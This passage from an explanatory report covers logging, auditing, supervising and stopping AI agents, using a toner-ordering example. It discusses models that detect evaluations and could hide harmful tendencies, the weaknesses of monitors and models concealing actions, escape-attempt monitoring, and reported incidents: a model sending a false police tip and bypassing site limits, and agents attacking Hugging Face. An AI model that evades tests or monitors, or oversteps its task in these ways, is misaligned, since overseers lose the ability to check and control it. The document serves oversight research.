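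Both figures call for caution because Akto sells software for monitoring agents and its survey was small. Akto's *The 2025 State of Agentic AI Security Report* (2025) reports a sample of more than 100 security leaders and architects. Even a random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points for the 38 percent figure and 7 for the 17 percent figure. The 17 percent figure may also understate coverage among organizations whose agents talk to each other, because 31 percent of respondents were not yet piloting or running agents, and many others may have had no agents that do so.

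Two later surveys by security companies also found large gaps. In WitnessAI's *The Hidden Cost of Enterprise AI* (2026), 49 percent of respondents had continuous monitoring and 18 percent had a formal inventory of all their agents. Salt Security's *The era of agentic security is here* (2026), a survey of more than 300 security leaders, reports that 48.9 percent of organisations could not monitor traffic from software such as agents. The surveys differed in their questions and respondents, so the increase from 38 percent in the earlier survey to 49 percent in WitnessAI's does not show that monitoring improved. But all three suggest that about half of organisations or more lack adequate monitoring, which is plausible even though the companies have an interest in saying so.

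Monitoring is also different from logging. A company can watch its agents live without keeping a record, or log every step and never look at the logs. A better test is whether it can produce the record when asked. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite a 2026 survey by Kiteworks and the Ponemon Institute in which half of organisations could not produce a complete record of AI access within one business day. That figure is second-hand, and their mistake about Akto's survey is a reason to check it.

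### Why better logs are not routine

Almost any firm can afford to store an agent's logs. If each step takes 5 kB and an order takes 40 steps, one order needs 200 kB and the firm's 200 orders need 40 MB a month. At an illustrative $20 a month per terabyte, storing six months of logs would cost the firm about half a cent a month. A company that handled ten million 40-step runs a day would produce 2 TB of logs daily. Storing six months of them, about 360 TB, would cost $7,200 a month, or $24 for every million runs.

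Some kinds of logging cost much more. An agent that works through the screen might save a 500 kB screenshot at each step, which would add 20 MB to each order's log and raise the large company's bill to more than $700,000 a month. Staff time also costs far more than storage. If the office manager spent one minute checking the log of each order, she would need more than three hours a month, worth about $100 at $30 an hour.

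Privacy is a more serious obstacle. A log of everything an agent reads may include employees' addresses or customers' letters, and European law requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need. This matters more for a hospital agent, whose log would be full of personal data, than for the toner order, which contains hardly any. Nian and colleagues suggest recording selectively, removing sensitive details, encrypting entries or storing only digests, but they haven't established which of these methods keep enough detail for an audit. A firm can put only digests in the chain and store the personal details separately, so that it can delete them later without breaking the chain.

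Trade secrets and incompatible formats are mainly problems between companies. A wholesaler may not want to reveal how its agent sets prices, and a developer may not want to disclose its instructions to the model. The supplies firm doesn't need that information to record its own agent's orders, and it can read its own log in any format.

Within a single firm, weak incentives are the most likely reason for not keeping better logs, although none of these surveys shows the cause. Developers have good reason to record enough to fix faults, but a detailed log can also be evidence against whoever keeps it. Entry 6 would help the developer argue that the firm had set up a careless approval screen, while a vague log would leave that in doubt. As with separate identities for agents, much of the benefit goes to outsiders who don't pay for the logging.

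Companies that sell agent platforms could solve much of this by making good logs the default. Nancy Wang, 1Password's chief technology officer, told Help Net Security that comprehensive audit logging "should not require custom engineering". Business customers can also demand it. In the same article, Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a Stanford research group on trustworthy AI, said that companies that adopt technical AI security standards early report faster sales to other businesses. He co-founded a company in this field, and he acknowledged that no large study has yet compared how often such companies have incidents.

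### Europe's logging duty

The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)* says the logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after it goes on sale, and monitor its operation.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* explains that providers, usually the developers, must keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other laws set a different period. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping* gives the same minimum for deployers. Six months may be too short if a dispute develops slowly, or if an attacker planted a memory in the agent long before that memory caused any harm.

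None of these duties applies yet, so Du and Chen are wrong to state that the logging obligation is already in force. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

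Unfinished technical standards were one reason for the delay. The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, but not the one on logging. Once the EU has officially listed a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. Without a listed standard on logging, companies have to work out for themselves what counts as an adequate log.

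Two logging standards are in preparation. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, will set out common capabilities and an information model for recording events, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. The other is the European draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). In June 2026, Adam Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* reported that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) lists June 2027 as the publication date for the European version of the international standard, which would leave developers less than six months to adapt before the first duties apply.

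The Act also leaves unclear whether developers must log an agent's tool calls, because Article 12 refers only to "events". On a narrow reading, a developer could log the system's inputs, final outputs and errors, and leave each tool's owner to record what the tool did. On a broader reading, the developer must log the calls too. The broader reading is more convincing, because an agent acts on its decisions through its tools, and a log without the calls would do little to help identify risks. But developers have to keep only the logs under their control, so they probably wouldn't have to keep the records of a tool's owner, such as a shop.

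*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a log of every tool call would not be enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak supervision. It argues that the log should therefore show how people and the system interacted. The toner order supports this argument. Entries 4 and 8 contain the tool calls, but only entry 6 shows that the office manager approved the order without seeing the quantity.

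The supplies firm probably has no logging duty under the Act. The Annex III areas named in itcko's *EU AI Omnibus* include recruitment, employee evaluation and access to education, but not buying toner. A firm in Europe could have logging duties if it began using the same agent to screen job applicants. A company that uses a general tool for a high-risk purpose can become its provider under the Act, so the firm could take on the developer's logging duties as well as its own.

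## Auditing and certifying an agent

A log helps people work out why an order went wrong, but the supplies firm wants some assurance before it relies on the agent. The agent's seller might offer proof that it has passed an independent audit. "Independent audit" could mean any of four checks, and only a test of the agent's behaviour always involves watching it work.

| Check | Who does it | What they see | What a pass means | How long it holds |
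|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of procedures | An accounting or audit firm | Policies, records and interviews with staff | The organisation does what its procedures require | For the period the audit covered, often the past year |
| Test of behaviour | The developer, the deployer or a testing company | The agent's actions on a set of tasks | The agent made few or no errors on tasks like these | Until the agent or its surroundings change |
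| Certification | A certification body | Whatever the standard demands: documents, tests or both | The organisation or product met the standard | Usually one to three years, with checks in between |
| Review of safety claims | Outside researchers | The developer's own report and anything else it shares | The reviewers broadly accept the developer's conclusion | For the models the report covers |

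The differences matter because an agent can pass one check and fail another. A developer might review every software change as its procedures require and still sell an agent that orders 120 cartridges instead of 12.

Audits of procedures are better at finding safeguards that have stopped working. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in a classifier used to filter for chemical and biological risks, which had gone unnoticed by the company for eleven months. A test of the model's abilities might not have revealed the gap, but an auditor who asked for the filter's records might have found it.

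### How many clean runs are enough

The supplies firm can test the agent on orders that its staff have already placed. It gives the agent the old stock lists, connects it to a copy of the shop that ships nothing, and compares the agent's orders with the correct ones. If the agent makes no mistakes in *n* independent runs, the highest error rate *p* that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence follows in two lines:

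(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 95 percent confidence, about 300 runs without an error support an error rate below 1 percent, and about 3,000 support one below 0.1 percent. An agent with a true error rate of 1 percent would complete 300 orders without a mistake only about 5 percent of the time.

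The table applies the rule to the firm, assuming that an employee whose time costs $30 an hour spends five minutes checking each run. The middle row shows the error rate at which mistakes would cost the firm as much as the agent saves, if each mistake cost the full $4,800. All the figures are illustrative.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Runs needed if one fails | Time to place that many clean orders | Cost of checking the clean runs |
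|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | About 475 | 6 weeks | $750 |
| 0.47% | 640 | About 1,010 | 3 months | $1,600 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | About 4,750 | 15 months | $7,500 |

The test orders also have to resemble the agent's real work. If the firm buys 30 kinds of product and tests each one 10 times, 300 clean runs support a low error rate overall. But for any single product, 10 clean runs rule out only error rates above about 26 percent.

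Rare traps are also easy to miss. Suppose the words "also in cartons of 10" appear on one product page in 200 and always mislead the agent. A random sample of 300 orders would have a 22 percent chance of including no such page. A tester who suspected the problem could find it with a few hand-picked orders, but those orders would not show the error rate in normal use, so the firm needs both kinds of test.

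A seller can also get a clean result by repeating the test. If an agent has a 1 percent error rate and the seller runs 20 batches of 300 orders, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one batch will be clean. Buyers should ask how many batches the seller ran, and whether it used the same orders to fix the agent's faults.

### Why a small change can void the result

A clean result is evidence only about the version the firm tested, so it may not hold if the developer replaces the model. At 200 orders a month, an agent whose model changes every two months places only 400 orders on each version. If all 400 are free of errors, the firm can rule out error rates above 0.75 percent, but it could never support a claim of 0.1 percent from real orders alone.

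A new tool allows actions that the tests never covered, such as cancelling an order. Changing a setting can matter as much. If the firm raises the limit for unapproved orders from $500 to $5,000, the $4,800 toner order no longer needs approval. Reid and colleagues point out that language models are sensitive to small changes in wording, so even rewording the instructions could affect the result. The shop might also redesign its product pages, which would change the agent's task even if nobody changed the agent.

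If the firm keeps the old orders and their correct answers, software can repeat the comparison after every change at little cost. The firm could also ask the developer for notice of updates and the option to stay on the old version until it finishes testing.

Certification bodies have a harder problem because they cannot inspect every update. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska et al., 2026) reports on a workshop of 30 experts in Valencia in March. Its open research questions include when a single certification is enough, who may suspend one, and what evidence should justify renewing one after an agent is given new tools.

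The EU's AI Act partly addresses the problem of certifying systems that change. The provider of a high-risk system must repeat its assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. A certificate for an agent could similarly list permitted changes, such as a new supplier, and lapse if the developer replaced the model.

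### When a model suspects a test

The rule of three assumes that an agent behaves the same way in a test as at work. Recent models make this harder to take for granted. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that, in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

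A model that suspects a test may not change its behavior, but the worst case is easy to calculate. If a model suspected a test in 96 percent of runs and always behaved perfectly when it did, only 12 of 300 clean runs would show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. Twelve clean runs rule out only error rates above about 22 percent. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1 percent would take about 7,500 clean runs, and more runs would not help if the model suspected every test.

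Whether a model can recognise a test matters far less for honest mistakes than for deliberate misbehaviour. A model that misreads "cartons of 10" will probably misread it whether or not it suspects a test, although suspicion might make it more careful. But a model that hid a harmful tendency during tests could pass any number of them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, may be more common than the company believes.

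Testers can make their tests more realistic. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), inconsistent data or unrealistic replies from tools can reveal to a model that it is being tested. The supplies firm has an advantage because it can test the agent on real past orders. It could also run a pilot in which the agent drafts each new order while an employee places the real one.

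Auditors can also use evidence from an agent's deployment. Weeks of public use without incident made METR (2026) more confident when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. But this evidence is available only after release, and it is weak for harms that are rare or hard to notice.

Testers learn about a model's suspicions largely from the text it writes while reasoning, so they may miss any it doesn't write down. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the institute's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

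### What developers disclose

A buyer who cannot run thorough tests might hope to rely on the developer's. The most systematic account of what developers publish comes from Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, released in February. They began with 95 candidates and selected 30 agents that met three sets of criteria at the end of 2025:

- **Agency:** the agent can work with little supervision, make at least three tool calls by itself, change things outside the chat, and handle loosely specified tasks.
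- **Impact:** the agent attracts substantial public interest, or its developer is worth at least $1 billion or belongs to one of several AI safety initiatives.
- **Practicality:** the agent is on public release, needs no software engineering to set up, and can do general-purpose work.

The index covers 12 chat assistants, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for business tasks. It leaves out specialised products, so an agent that only orders office supplies would not qualify.

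Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no information about third-party testing for 23, and could document such testing for only three: Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Some cases are hard to classify, such as HubSpot, which reports that an outside company tested the security of its Breeze agents but gives no method or results. Business platforms, the kind of product the supplies firm might buy, had the largest gaps, with no public information in 66 percent of the safety fields.

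Compliance standards, mostly for information security, were much more common, and only five of the 30 agents had none documented. If the other 25 each had at least one, then at least 20 agents had a documented compliance standard but no published safety results. A buyer who asks only whether an agent is "compliant" would learn very little about how it behaves.

Staufer and colleagues also warn that documents about a model can give buyers false assurance about an agent built on it. An agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions, and often no single company controls all of them. They found agent-specific safety documents for only four products.

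The index records public information, so a gap does not prove that nobody ran a test. Staufer and colleagues gave developers four weeks to correct their entries. Developers of 23 percent of the agents responded in some way, but only four of the 30 entries received substantive comments. A developer might also show results privately to a large customer, so large customers have reason to ask for them.

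The earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), covered 67 agents and had a response rate of 36 percent. It found public internal safety evaluations for 7.5 percent of agents and external ones for 9 percent. The shares in the newer index are about 17 and 10 percent, but the increase may not reflect greater openness, because the newer index concentrates on widely used products from large companies and leaves out the small academic projects that made up about a quarter of the first.

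Since the index's cut-off date, outside scrutiny has grown mainly at the largest developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. A buyer can learn little from either step about a business platform that another company has built on these developers' models.

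### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic argued in its August report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend, was low as of July. The company's previous rating was "very low", according to ai.rud.is. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

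Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because of its models' limited capabilities rather than its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

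A headline that METR "agreed" with Anthropic would therefore be accurate but misleading. A conclusion that depends on limited capabilities also goes out of date quickly. The review appeared on 20 October, more than three months after the report's coverage date of 15 July. By METR's estimate, the length of tasks that models can complete almost doubles in that time.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions in response to its comments.

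METR had much more access for two publications on 5 November, but it could publish less of what it saw. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers advance faster. In the companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR and Anthropic disagree on this point, and readers cannot check who is right.

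### The standards on offer

A developer that wants a certificate can choose between schemes with very different scopes.

| Standard | What it covers | What the assessor examines | Who pays | How long a certificate lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | Policies, risk assessments and records | The organisation | Three years, with yearly checks |
| AIUC-1 | A particular AI agent and the controls around it | Documents and tests of the agent | The agent's developer | One year, with tests every quarter |
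| European harmonised standards | High-risk AI systems under the AI Act | Technical documents and the provider's quality management, sometimes with tests | The provider | Up to four or five years, where an outside body issues one |

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, requires an organisation to assign responsibility for AI, assess its risks and correct problems. Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic are among the certified organisations. The standard applies only to organisations, so an agent cannot be certified under it. A certificate may cover only part of a company, so buyers should check that its scope includes the team responsible for the agent.

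AIUC-1 is closer to what the supplies firm needs. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, introduced it in 2025 to cover agents' security, safety and reliability, among other things. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, was an early holder of the certificate. AIUC-1's regular tests suit a product that changes often, but the supplies firm still cannot tell from a certificate how well an agent reads its stock list.

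No agent can yet be certified against the full set of European standards, because most of the standards are still in preparation and the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have been postponed. When those duties apply, providers will be able to assess their own systems for most of the listed high-risk uses. Outside bodies will mainly assess some biometric systems and products such as medical devices that already need an outside assessment.

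### Voluntary certificates or compulsory audits

Voluntary certification works best when the party that would bear the losses requires it. American insurers supported Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products in 1894, because they paid for the fires that faulty products caused. An insurer that covers an agent's mistakes has a similar reason to want a demanding test, and it can change its conditions for coverage much faster than a legislature can change a law.

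However, insurers care mainly about the losses they cover, which may not include harm to strangers. Buyers also overlook some risks. In the 2025 index, compliance standards are common and safety results are rare, which suggests that business customers have mostly asked for data security. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting has been insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed.

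Compulsory audits would cover developers that never volunteer for one, but auditors need something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing audits before the science can support them. Companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could verify, and researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A law that required today's tests could reward developers for training models to pass those tests.

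Her objection is strong for catastrophic risk but much weaker for ordinary reliability. An auditor can check how many runs a developer did, on which version and with which tools, and how many failed. A law could require developers to publish those figures without setting a pass mark.

Independence is a problem for both approaches. In every scheme in the table, the company being assessed pays any outside assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to keep the client happy. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company also offers insurance linked to its own standard. Because claims cost it money, it has a reason to keep the standard strict, but it also has a reason to certify more customers.

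The problem remains even without the fee. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR's staff have close social ties to Anthropic's, that METR is understaffed, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

METR has published sharp criticism of Anthropic, so social ties have not silenced it. This is reasonable evidence that the reviewers are honest, but it doesn't show what would happen if a finding threatened a major release. Investors find audits of company accounts useful even though the companies pay the auditors. But those auditors work under legal rules on independence and can be sued or lose their licences, while AI evaluators have no comparable regime.

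Changing how auditors are hired and paid can make their reports more accurate. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in a two-year experiment with auditors who measured factories' pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In the experiment, some factories were randomly assigned an auditor paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked a sample of the readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

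The same arrangement could work for agents if developers paid into a common fund and a regulator assigned the auditors. It would work better for checks that have a clear right answer, as pollution readings do, than for judgments about catastrophic risk. Such audits would be worth their cost for agents that handle medical records or large sums, and for models used in thousands of products. The supplies firm would learn more and spend less by replaying 640 of its own orders, at a cost of about $1,600.

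## Supervising an agent, stopping it and reporting incidents

The supplies firm can replay old orders to estimate how often its agent goes wrong. Once the agent places real orders, a person or a system still has to notice any bad order, stop it and tell the people it affects.

### Four ways to supervise

The most cautious arrangement is for the office manager to approve every order. At 3 minutes each, 200 orders take her 10 hours a month, which is acceptable because the agent saves about 150 hours. A company with 100 such agents would need 1,000 hours of approvals a month, the work of about six full-time staff. The table compares this with three methods that take less staff time, using illustrative figures.

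| Method | What the office manager does | Her time a month | The order for 120 cartridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Checks every order before the agent places it | 10 hours | She can stop it if she reads the quantity |
| Approve a plan | Spends 15 minutes a week on a list of intended purchases | 1 hour | She can stop it if the list says 120 |
| Review a sample | Checks one order in 10 afterwards | 1 hour | She has a 10 percent chance of seeing it, once the shop has it |
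| Answer alarms | Checks the orders that a monitor holds back, say 20 a month | 1 hour | The monitor holds it if the quantity looks unusual |

NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as a way to reduce the number of requests an agent makes. They suit predictable work such as reordering paper. But a plan protects the firm only if ordinary software checks each order against it and stops the agent when they differ. The plan also has to cover surprises, such as the usual toner being out of stock. The agent then needs either a new approval or permission to choose a substitute, and every such permission leaves more room for mistakes.

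Sampling is better at finding common faults than rare ones. If the agent gets one order in 100 wrong, it makes about two mistakes a month, and a one-in-10 sample has only a 19 percent chance of including either. If a faulty update spoils one order in 10, the same sample has an 88 percent chance of revealing the problem within a month.

### What people do when an agent asks permission

Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of permission requests. This doesn't prove that they were careless, since most requests are harmless. The more important measure is how many harmful requests users refuse, which can't be determined from the approval rate.

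Medicine has a longer record of the same problem. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of the drug safety alerts in prescribing software. Many of those overrides were justified, but doctors learn to dismiss an alert that is usually wrong.

Many users eventually switch approvals off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in, which may be better supervision than reflexive approval. This works less well for purchasing than for programming, where users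 are often at the screen while the agent works and can restore an earlier version of their code.

Fatigue is worst when mistakes are rare. If one order in 1,000 is bad, the office manager would see a bad one about every five months. NIST compares the problem to attacks in which criminals send someone login requests until the person taps "approve" out of habit. It adds that thoughtless approvals undermine the accountability that approvals are supposed to provide.

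A screen that showed "120 cartridges, $4,800; last order 12" would help, since the one in the toner log didn't show the quantity. The firm could also plant bad orders, much as airports insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert and measure how many they catch. If the office manager approved three out of 10, the firm would know not to rely on her approval alone.

### Can automatic monitors keep up?

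Software can read far more than people can. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for models that had reached the open internet during tests. At 3 minutes a transcript, reading them all would have taken about 12,000 people a year.

Monitors can also act before harm occurs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that watches for models trying to escape a testing environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

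The main doubt is reliability. Anthropic built a different monitor to replace most approvals in Claude Code. It reported in 2026 that the monitor wrongly blocked only 0.4 percent of ordinary actions but missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. If false alarms are independent and occur in 0.4 percent of actions, they would interrupt about 15 percent of the supplies firm's 40-step orders, or 30 a month. A company with 100 agents would have 3,000 false alarms a month. Handling them at 3 minutes each would occupy about one full-time employee instead of six.

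That is a large saving, but if one order in 1,000 were bad, the employee would still get about 180 false alarms for each real one. People would soon dismiss alarms as readily as they approve requests.

A monitor may also miss the same things as the agent. If both run on the same model, both may misread "also in cartons of 10". A line of ordinary code that holds any order for more than three times the usual quantity would catch the toner order every time, but such checks catch only the kinds of mistake that somebody anticipated.

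Deliberate concealment is a harder problem. In its September assessment of models that had attacked real systems during security tests, Anthropic reported that Claude never tried to hide evidence of its actions. This is reassuring about those models, but it makes finding them weak evidence that monitors would catch a model that did hide its actions. Agents are also becoming harder to monitor, according to Taylor and colleagues. And monitors can stop working without anyone noticing, as one of Anthropic's filters did for eleven months.

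Only automatic monitoring can grow as fast as the number of agents, so large deployments will have to depend on it. At present it is better at choosing cases for people to review than at replacing the reviewers. For the supplies firm, the quantity rule, a card limit and the office manager's approval of exceptions would take perhaps an hour a month.

### Stopping an agent partway

A firm has to be able to stop an agent faster than the agent can spend. If the supplies agent got stuck and placed a $480 order every 45 seconds, it would spend $38,400 while the office manager was in an hour-long meeting. An automatic pause after three orders for the same product in a day would limit the loss to $1,440. When someone does raise the alarm, a sensible sequence is:

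1. Block new actions by revoking the agent's access and freezing its card.
2. Halt work in progress, including other running copies and any jobs the agent has passed on. A wholesaler's agent might still be working on yesterday's request.
3. Save the log and the agent's memory before anyone restarts or deletes it.
4. List what the agent changed, and cancel or reverse what needs undoing, starting with orders that have not shipped.
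5. Find the fault and test the fix before letting the agent resume.

Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can cause a new error. In the toner log, the agent placed the order at 10:03:43 and updated the stock list two seconds later. If someone had stopped it in between, the list would still have shown no toner on order, and the agent might have bought it again after restarting. The firm should therefore compare the stock list with the shop's records before step 5.

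The firm also needs to decide who may stop the agent. An agent can order at night and during holidays, so at least one other employee should know how to switch it off and have permission to do so without asking.

### What can be undone

| What the agent did | Whether the firm can undo it |
|---|---|
| Changed the stock list | Yes, if the software keeps earlier versions |
| Placed an order that has not shipped | Usually, perhaps for a fee |
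| Bought goods that have arrived | Only if the shop accepts returns |
| Paid by card | Sometimes, through a refund or chargeback |
| Paid in a stablecoin | Only if the seller sends the money back |
| Deleted a file that had no backup | No |
| Emailed confidential prices to a competitor | No, because the competitor may already have read them |

Irreversible actions appear to be rare. In its study of autonomy, Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through its developer interface looked irreversible. The estimate is rough, because a model classified the actions, sometimes without information about what happened afterwards. If the same share held for the supplies agent, about 64 of its 8,000 actions a month would be irreversible, and a person could approve them all in about three hours. But the share depends heavily on the job, since an agent that answers customers'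 letters takes an irreversible action each time it sends a reply.

A firm may check orders less carefully when mistakes cost little to undo. With a 15 percent returns fee, a bad order costs the firm $648, while a 3-minute check costs $1.50 in staff time. Even if checks caught every mistake, checking all orders would save money only if more than about one in 430 was bad. If the shop refused returns, a bad order would cost $4,320, and the threshold would fall to one in 2,880. If returns were free, the firm would save money by not checking at all, and the shop would bear the cost of handling the returned goods.

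A returns fee therefore gives the firm a reason to keep checking. But making actions hard to undo just to encourage care would be a mistake, because being able to undo them makes it safe to give an agent more freedom. A short delay is often better. If the shop held unusually large orders for an hour before shipping them, either side could cancel at almost no cost.

### Two incidents that took time to trace

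A firm can stop or reverse an agent's actions only if it knows about them. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website while doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic discovered this more than two months later (Mitchell, *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026) and told the police on 7 October. The police then found the tip in the website's records. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, so it does not seem to have misled any detectives.

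Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) appeared two days after the call to the police. The company said it had briefed the White House on the cases involving government websites, notified each agency, and found minimal real-world impact. According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), the company also changed its training and cut off live web access for internal evaluations.

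The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was much more serious, and Hugging Face noticed it first. It lasted from 9 to 13 July and involved about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face said that agents greatly increase the amount of evidence defenders have to interpret. One person spending 10 seconds on each action would need about 49 hours just to read them all.

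On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day without realising that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI found signs of a problem in its own systems on 19 July and began revoking credentials. It made the connection only on 20 July, 11 days after the attack began, when it asked Hugging Face for help and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials in question.

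OpenAI and two independent firms published technical reports on 26 August. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything. California's lawsuit followed in November.

In both cases, the people affected could not identify the source themselves. The police had the tip on file but did not know that an AI had written it, and Hugging Face knew that agents had attacked it but not whose they were. The source became known only because the developer found the problem in its own records and came forward. Anthropic and OpenAI have large security teams and strong reasons to study their own models, but an ordinary company whose agent fills in the wrong form might never find out. Two known cases cannot show how often this happens, because untraced incidents are not counted.

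### Who must report what

Binding rules on reporting AI incidents apply mainly to developers, and several have yet to take effect.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What they report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider, to national authorities | Serious incidents, such as deaths or serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for the gravest cases | In practice, waits for the high-risk rules in December 2027 and August 2028 |
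| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Provider, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | Since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to a state office | Safety incidents | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

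California's law defines frontier developers as those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers only deaths or injuries caused by stolen models or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The false tip would not have qualified. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it would probably have qualified only if the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. The EU's voluntary code is broader. It includes serious cybersecurity breaches and gives developers five days to report them.

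These deadlines generally run from when the developer learns of an incident, so a 15-day limit would not have shortened the two months in which Anthropic did not know about the tip. A strict deadline might discourage a company from looking for incidents, unless the law also requires it to monitor its models.

None of these rules would require the supplies firm to report the toner order. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, a European firm that deploys one will have to report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. For most small firms, data protection law matters more. If a European firm's agent emailed customers' details to a stranger, the firm would usually have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning about it.

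### Voluntary practices and the lack of rehearsal

Federal agencies have begun to fill the gap with advice. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published in October, sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The reporting stage covers coordinating with the people affected, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but the agencies say they may also apply to organisations that deploy them.

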